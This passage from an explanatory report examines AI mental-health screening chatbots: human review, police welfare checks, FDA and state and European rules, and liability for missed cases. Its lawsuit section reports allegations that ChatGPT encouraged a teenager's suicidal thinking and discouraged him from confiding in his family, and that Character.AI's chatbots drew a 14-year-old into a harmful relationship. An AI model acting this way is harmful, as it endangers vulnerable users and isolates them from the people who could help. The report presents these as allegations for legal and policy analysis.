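Having too few staff makes both problems worse. At the FDA meeting, Omer Liran, one of the advisers, asked how to stop companies from meeting a "human in the loop" requirement with an inadequate team. Chase Chick, the head of a company whose app brings in licensed counsellors, replied that regulators should require enough professionals for the number of users, and hold those professionals accountable if they can't keep up. Holding them accountable could put a junior reviewer's licence at risk for a staffing decision the company made.

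Kabrel and colleagues add that in many health systems, the care coordinators who would do much of this reviewing are already overworked and badly paid, and often leave. A company that advertises human review could make the claim meaningful by publishing how many alerts each reviewer handles, how long people wait at night and on weekends, and how many of those people the team reaches. Sona's researchers reported much of this, including unflattering results, which is more than most companies have done.

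### When the police come

If a person describes a concrete plan and then stops replying, a clinician hundreds of miles away can do little except request an emergency visit. But a visit from the police may frighten or humiliate the person, or end in a confrontation or a forced stay in hospital.

Sona's researchers warn that sending people to emergency services can undermine trust and infringe their autonomy, especially if they already have a therapist who could have helped. It may also teach them to say less, as a false alarm at school might.

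Sona and MindSpot rarely involved the police. Sona's clinicians requested one welfare check in 365 alerts, and MindSpot's therapists notified the police about three of 9,061 people. In both services, a clinician first assessed the person or tried to. A company that sent officers based on a classifier alone would send them to many more people who were in no danger. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was still deciding when to contact the police about a teenager, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent.

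The result of a visit is also hard to interpret. The Sona user who had described a plan by text told the police that they had no intention of acting on it. The user may have meant this, the crisis may have passed, or the user may have said whatever would make the officers leave. A mental health worker might have been better able to tell which. The clinician had asked a mental health crisis service for help, but the police still made the visit.

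## What do regulators and courts require?

In the United States, a chatbot that talks to people about low mood may not need a regulator's approval, while one that diagnoses depression is a medical device. Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do, so two products that hold almost the same conversation can fall under different rules. European and British device law is similar. California and New York also require some chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis service, but neither requires a person to follow up.

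### What the maker intends

The FDA regulates medical devices in the US. Its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) explains that software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA can infer this intent from what the company says and how it designs and sells the product, so a disclaimer saying "this is not a diagnosis" doesn't necessarily keep a product from being a device. Still, most mental health apps are sold as wellness products that the FDA has never reviewed.

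*General Wellness* (2026), guidance the agency issued on 6 January, explains the wellness category. A product qualifies if it has only a general wellness use and poses a low risk. Its maker can claim that it reduces stress or improves sleep, and can mention a condition in a limited way, for example by claiming that tracking sleep and exercise "may help living well with anxiety". A claim to treat an anxiety disorder would take the product out of the category.

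Screening also seems not to qualify as a wellness use. The guidance excludes products whose makers say they are for screening or diagnosis, or whose interface refers to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds. This exclusion appears in a part about products that measure the body, such as watches that estimate blood pressure, so applying it to a text chatbot is an inference. But the basic rule, that wellness software must be unrelated to diagnosing disease, applies to all software.

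The same part of the guidance allows a product to tell users that seeing a health professional may be helpful, as long as it doesn't name a disease, call the result abnormal or use a clinical threshold. None of the guidance's nine worked examples is a chatbot. If this applies to chatbots, a wellness app could say "it may help to talk to a doctor" but not "you scored 14, and about 4 in 10 people with a positive result have depression". The second message is much more informative, but a company can avoid review by leaving it out.

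Separate rules apply to software that advises clinicians. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, such software isn't a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from the body, it must work from ordinary medical information, it must support a clinician's decision, and it must let the clinician check the basis for its recommendations. Software that makes recommendations to patients fails the third condition.

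Taken together, the FDA's documents suggest this treatment:

| What the software does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Offers relaxation exercises to "manage stress" | Wellness product, no review |
| Gives people with a diagnosed condition a coping "skill of the day" | Device, but the FDA doesn't enforce its requirements |
| Tells a user whether they have depression | Device |
| Gives a clinician possible diagnoses and the reasons for them | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |
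| Alerts a clinician to a life-threatening condition | Device |

The last two rows could both apply to a single product. A referral chatbot's summary of a patient's symptoms for a therapist might not be regulated, but its crisis alert might be, because a clinician who has to act at once can't check the software's reasoning. A language model that outputs only an estimated PHQ-9 score could also fail the fourth condition. The FDA recommends giving clinicians a plain description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, and telling them what information is missing for the individual patient.

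An older FDA policy on software functions, still in force, leaves a significant loophole for simple screeners. It lists some products that may be devices but that the agency chooses not to regulate, including software that uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. The developer of a chatbot that only delivers the PHQ-9 could plausibly argue that it belongs in this category. The argument would be weaker for a chatbot that infers depression from free conversation.

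General-purpose chatbots are even harder to fit into this system. If a user asks ChatGPT whether they are depressed, the diagnostic purpose comes from the user, and the company can say it never intended the product for diagnosis.

### From a prescription to a diagnosis at home

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to regulate devices that use generative AI for mental health. Ami Bhatt, who chaired the meeting, said at the start that it wouldn't focus on general-purpose tools.

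The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the hypothetical product that the advisers discussed, a prescription chatbot that imitates a conversation with a therapist, for adults aged 22 and over to use alone at home. In the example, a doctor prescribes it to a patient diagnosed with major depression who has become tearful under stress and keeps refusing therapy, but is willing to try software.

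The advisers saw benefits in this, including shorter waits and help for people in rural areas. They also worried about missed signs of self-harm, invented advice and changes in the model's behaviour over time. The prescription provides some protection, because a clinician can first look for other causes, such as substance use or a metabolic disorder, and agree a plan with the patient in case the symptoms get worse. The advisers suggested adding a one-tap button for reaching further support, including emergency services.

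The FDA then asked about three ways the company might expand its market:

| Change | Why the advisers saw more risk | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| **Sale without a prescription to people with diagnosed depression** | Nobody confirms who is using it or how ill they are | Use only for mild depression, proof of diagnosis, and results as good as with supervision |
| **Diagnosis and treatment of people with no diagnosis** | The software must rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials, and a way to stop or escalate when unsure |
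| **Diagnosis and treatment of several conditions related to sadness** | More conditions mean more ways to confuse or overlook them | All of this, plus several kinds of assessment and long-term research |

Each change removes a check that someone else had performed. In the second, the software takes over the whole job, which the advisers concluded current AI systems couldn't do reliably, according to the FDA's minutes. They considered the third change the riskiest. They also feared that poorer patients would get the chatbot while others saw a human.

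The advisers wanted even stricter standards for anyone aged 21 or under. They called for large trials in young people, run with child specialists, and continuous oversight by a clinician. They were strongly uncomfortable with letting young people use such a product without a prescription or a clinician.

None of the scenarios covered a product that only screens. Such a product would do less than the second one, because it wouldn't treat or claim to diagnose anyone. But if a user took a negative result as an all-clear, it would share the second product's main weakness, since nobody else would be checking for suicidal thoughts or a physical illness.

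### The evidence they asked for

The committee wanted trials that compare the software with something better than a waiting list, exclude as few patients as possible, and measure both PHQ-9 scores and how people function. It also asked for data on how often the software misses safety events, such as a disclosure of suicidal thoughts (the false-negative rate). Clinicians would be closely involved in testing at first, and their role would shrink in steps.

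Measuring a false-negative rate takes far more participants than most chatbot trials have had. If 1% of participants had a crisis during a trial, a trial of 500 people would include about five crises. Even if the software detected all five, its true false-negative rate could plausibly be as high as 45%. To show with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than one crisis in 20, a trial would need about 5,900 participants, enough for about 59 crises, and the software would have to detect every one. Someone would also have to identify the crises independently of the software.

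The committee wanted companies to monitor their products after they go on sale for changes in performance, overuse and use for purposes the FDA hadn't approved. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, doubted that this could work, telling the meeting that evaluating constantly changing systems is nearly impossible, especially for an understaffed agency. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, thought developers should do the continuous testing while the FDA audits their methods. Two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed giving independent researchers access to the models so that they could simulate crises.

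### Does a wellness app stay a wellness app?

Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, argued at the meeting that existing FDA rules deal with the main risks of wellness tools. He wanted the committee to confirm that generative AI products can be low-risk under those rules, and warned against overly prescriptive new ones. Slingshot presents Ash as support for people with stress and relationship problems, to be used alongside professional care.

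Zuckerman replied that wellness and mental health care overlap too much for this distinction to work, because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy will heed a warning to get professional help. She argued that new devices of this kind should require randomised trials, and that those for major depression should be available only by prescription.

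Slingshot's own research supports Zuckerman's view of who uses the app. In the sample that Tieleman and colleagues studied, most users screened positive for depression, and most reported at least some of the thoughts covered by item 9. Those who filled in the questionnaire may have been more distressed than other users, but this is hardly a population with only everyday stress. Hull can cite the audit of Ash, in which there were few known misses, as evidence that the company handles many risky conversations well, but the audit also shows that not all the conversations are low-risk.

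Regulators could base their rules for wellness chatbots on who actually uses them. They could require a company whose users often report suicidal thoughts to show how its product responds, whatever its advertising claims. The cost would fall hardest on small developers, several of whom told the committee that the FDA's process was already slow and expensive. One speaker was the head of Kintsugi, which screens for depression from the sound of a person's voice and was then preparing an FDA application.

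### Has the FDA authorised anything since?

No generative AI device for mental health appears to have FDA authorisation. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page by the maker of a mental health app, found none among the 1,614 AI devices on the agency's list in September 2026. In late October, *can a chatbot diagnose you?* (Moen, 2026) reported that no chatbot was authorised to diagnose a mental disorder. The list includes six AI tools that help clinicians diagnose autism, which seems inconsistent with the FDA's 2025 statement that it had authorised no AI device for mental health uses.

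Some unauthorised products have reached patients through the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, which lets selected companies offer such devices as part of clinician-supervised treatment, including for depression and anxiety. The companies collect data and are expected to apply for authorisation later. They can also ask the FDA not to enforce certain other rules, including those on informed consent and ethics review.

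In August 2026, the FDA admitted SonderMind and Limbic, whose referral chatbot the NHS uses. Limbic's new product, Unpacked, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the telephone in an AI voice. Licensed clinicians supervise every patient and receive real-time safety alerts, according to *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. Patients with suicidal thoughts aren't eligible, and MedTech Dive reports that SonderMind's app excludes them too.

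Excluding these patients is a sensible precaution, but it makes it harder to learn how often such software misses a crisis, which the committee wanted to know. Few crises will occur in a trial that excludes people at risk. The exclusion also can't keep out everyone at risk, because someone with no suicidal thoughts at the start can develop them a month later.

Limbic's published results also don't establish the miss rate, which a clinic would need to know. Innolitics reports that the part of Limbic's system that detects risk to the patient or to others had an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and a score of 0.69 is compatible with any sensitivity from about 53% to 100%.

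On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on regulating generative AI devices and asked for comments. The agency proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach but asks for refinements. According to Innolitics, the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

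That would go against what Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, urged at the November meeting. He said that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates their problems later. Ross Harper, Limbic's chief executive, sees it differently. He told Fierce Healthcare, for *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, that the existing rules predate generative AI and that the pilot is a way to use the technology responsibly. Patients, doctors and companies sent in hundreds of comments on the discussion paper, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

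### Three state laws

States have moved faster than the FDA, but mostly to regulate companionship and therapy rather than screening.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

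New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer users who show signs of either to a crisis service. The chatbot must also remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

In August 2025, Illinois instead reserved therapy for licensed professionals. Its law counts diagnosing a person's mental health as therapy, so a company that offers the public an AI diagnosis of depression there would take a large legal risk. Even a licensed therapist may not use AI to detect a client's emotions or mental state, which could rule out some kinds of passive screening during treatment. Self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy is exempt. The state's professional regulator can impose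 fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law contains no crisis protocol, perhaps because legislators expected a human professional to be present.

California requires chatbot operators to report how many referrals they make, but that count shows little about missed cases. Suppose 1,000 users express suicidal thoughts and a chatbot refers 600 of them, along with 400 people who were in no danger. The operator would report 1,000 referrals, the same number as if the chatbot had referred exactly the right 1,000 users. California also requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, which could help if the state makes them report their error rates.

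### Europe and the UK

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. Lifestyle and well-being software is exempt, which leads to the same argument about the maker's intentions as in the US. Software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent certification organisation, called a notified body, has to assess it before it goes on sale.

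The EU's AI Act treats AI devices that need this outside assessment as high-risk systems, whose makers must also manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The EU is phasing these duties in, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed that most of them no longer apply directly to medical devices. A separate rule requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system.

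The Act also bans emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices. The Commission's guidelines treat the analysis of written text as outside it, so the ban would not stop software from scanning students' writing for distress. European data protection law, which may have kept Facebook's human reviewers out of the EU, is a bigger obstacle to text scanning.

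In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. Under its 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology, whether a product counts as a device depends on its purpose and how much its software does. A digital leaflet isn't a device, but software that processes a person's answers to help diagnose depression could well be one. Much medical software in Great Britain is still in the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products. Limbic obtained the higher class IIa certification for its referral chatbot in 2023.

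NICE has no power to authorise or ban an app. In 2023 it conditionally recommended several digital treatments for depression in NHS Talking Therapies services, with support from a clinician, while researchers gather more evidence. Those recommendations cover treatment of people a clinician has assessed, not screening. NICE also advises against using risk scales to decide who gets care after self-harm, which is a reason for NHS services not to turn patients away because a chatbot has rated them as low risk.

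| | Does it cover screening? | What must follow a detected risk? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US device law** | Yes, if the maker intends a medical use | Depends on the device and its conditions of approval | FDA |
| **California** | Only within companion chatbots | Referral to a crisis service | Mainly injured users, in court |
| **New York** | Only within AI companions | Referral to a crisis service | Attorney general |
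| **Illinois** | Yes, if it amounts to diagnosis or therapy | No set procedure | Professional regulator |
| **EU** | Yes, if the maker intends a medical use | No set procedure, but makers must control known risks | National authorities |
| **UK** | Yes, if the maker intends a medical use | No set procedure, but makers must control known risks | MHRA |

European and British device makers also have to report serious incidents to the authorities. A death after a missed warning could count as one if the software's failure may have contributed. But the company has to learn of the death first, which may never happen if the app's users are anonymous.

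### Lawsuits over ignored warnings

The lawsuits so far mostly concern chatbots that allegedly kept talking to people in danger. They involve general-purpose and companion chatbots, not depression screeners.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

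OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other, since a chatbot can repeat a hotline number many times in a conversation that is otherwise making things worse.

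An earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, began in a Florida federal court in October 2024. The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had drawn him into a harmful relationship and that the app lacked proper safeguards. The company argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as free speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and allowed most of the claims to continue, including product liability claims about the app's design. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

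State governments then began to sue. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it had endangered children. By then, the company had stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The company also faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms when the eight states sued.

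The states' cases may be easier to win in one respect, because a state that accuses a company of misleading consumers can focus on what the company promised and knew, while a family generally has to prove that the chatbot contributed to a particular death.

### Who is liable for a missed case?

Suppose a screening chatbot tells a depressed woman that she probably isn't depressed. She puts off seeing a doctor and later harms herself. To win an ordinary negligence claim in the US, she would have to show three things, each of them uncertain: that the company owed her a duty of care, that it fell short of a reasonable standard, and that this caused her injury.

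A therapist clearly owes a duty to a patient, but the law is much less clear about a wellness app whose terms say it provides no care. Failing to detect a user's depression also doesn't prove that the company was careless, because even a screener that works as designed misses some depressed people. The user would have a stronger case if the company had known of a better cut-off, hidden its miss rate, or ignored what she wrote about suicide.

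Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because she would need to show that a correct result would probably have changed what happened. A company's lawyers would surely cite the DISCOVER trial, in which feedback made little measurable difference, and point out that Sona's clinicians couldn't reach many people.

A company that detects a risk and does nothing may be easier to sue than one that never looked, because its own records show that it had a warning. This could discourage companies from monitoring conversations at all. New York, however, requires companies that offer AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect risk, which gives them a reason to monitor.

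The FDA's advisers discussed liability without resolving it. Dr Clarkson, a committee member, asked whether responsibility would lie with developers, clinicians or patients. Jacobson said that developers should bear most of it when a tool directly causes harm, but that misuse by others complicates the question. He cautioned against expecting perfection and compared these systems to self-driving cars, which people judge against human drivers. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that the clinics and services using the software usually carry the liability now, because technology companies have no equivalent of the malpractice system.

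The FDA's rules on decision-support software may increase the clinician's share of responsibility for missed diagnoses. Such software can be exempt from device regulation partly because a clinician can check its reasoning and doesn't mainly rely on it. If the software misses a patient's depression, its maker can argue that the final judgement was the clinician's. But a clinician with ten minutes per patient may have too little time to make that judgement independently.

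FDA authorisation could make it harder for patients to sue, and Abrams warned the committee that companies might use it as a legal defence. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) gives this concern some support, because it blocked many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. An earlier decision, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), gave much less protection to makers of devices cleared because they resemble existing ones. A company's liability for a missed case could therefore depend partly on which type of FDA review its chatbot went through.

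The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make some compensation claims easier. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. Injured people can claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. If a case is too technically complex for them to prove fully, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, provided they show that this is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise, for instance by showing how it tested the software and how often it expected the software to miss someone with depression.
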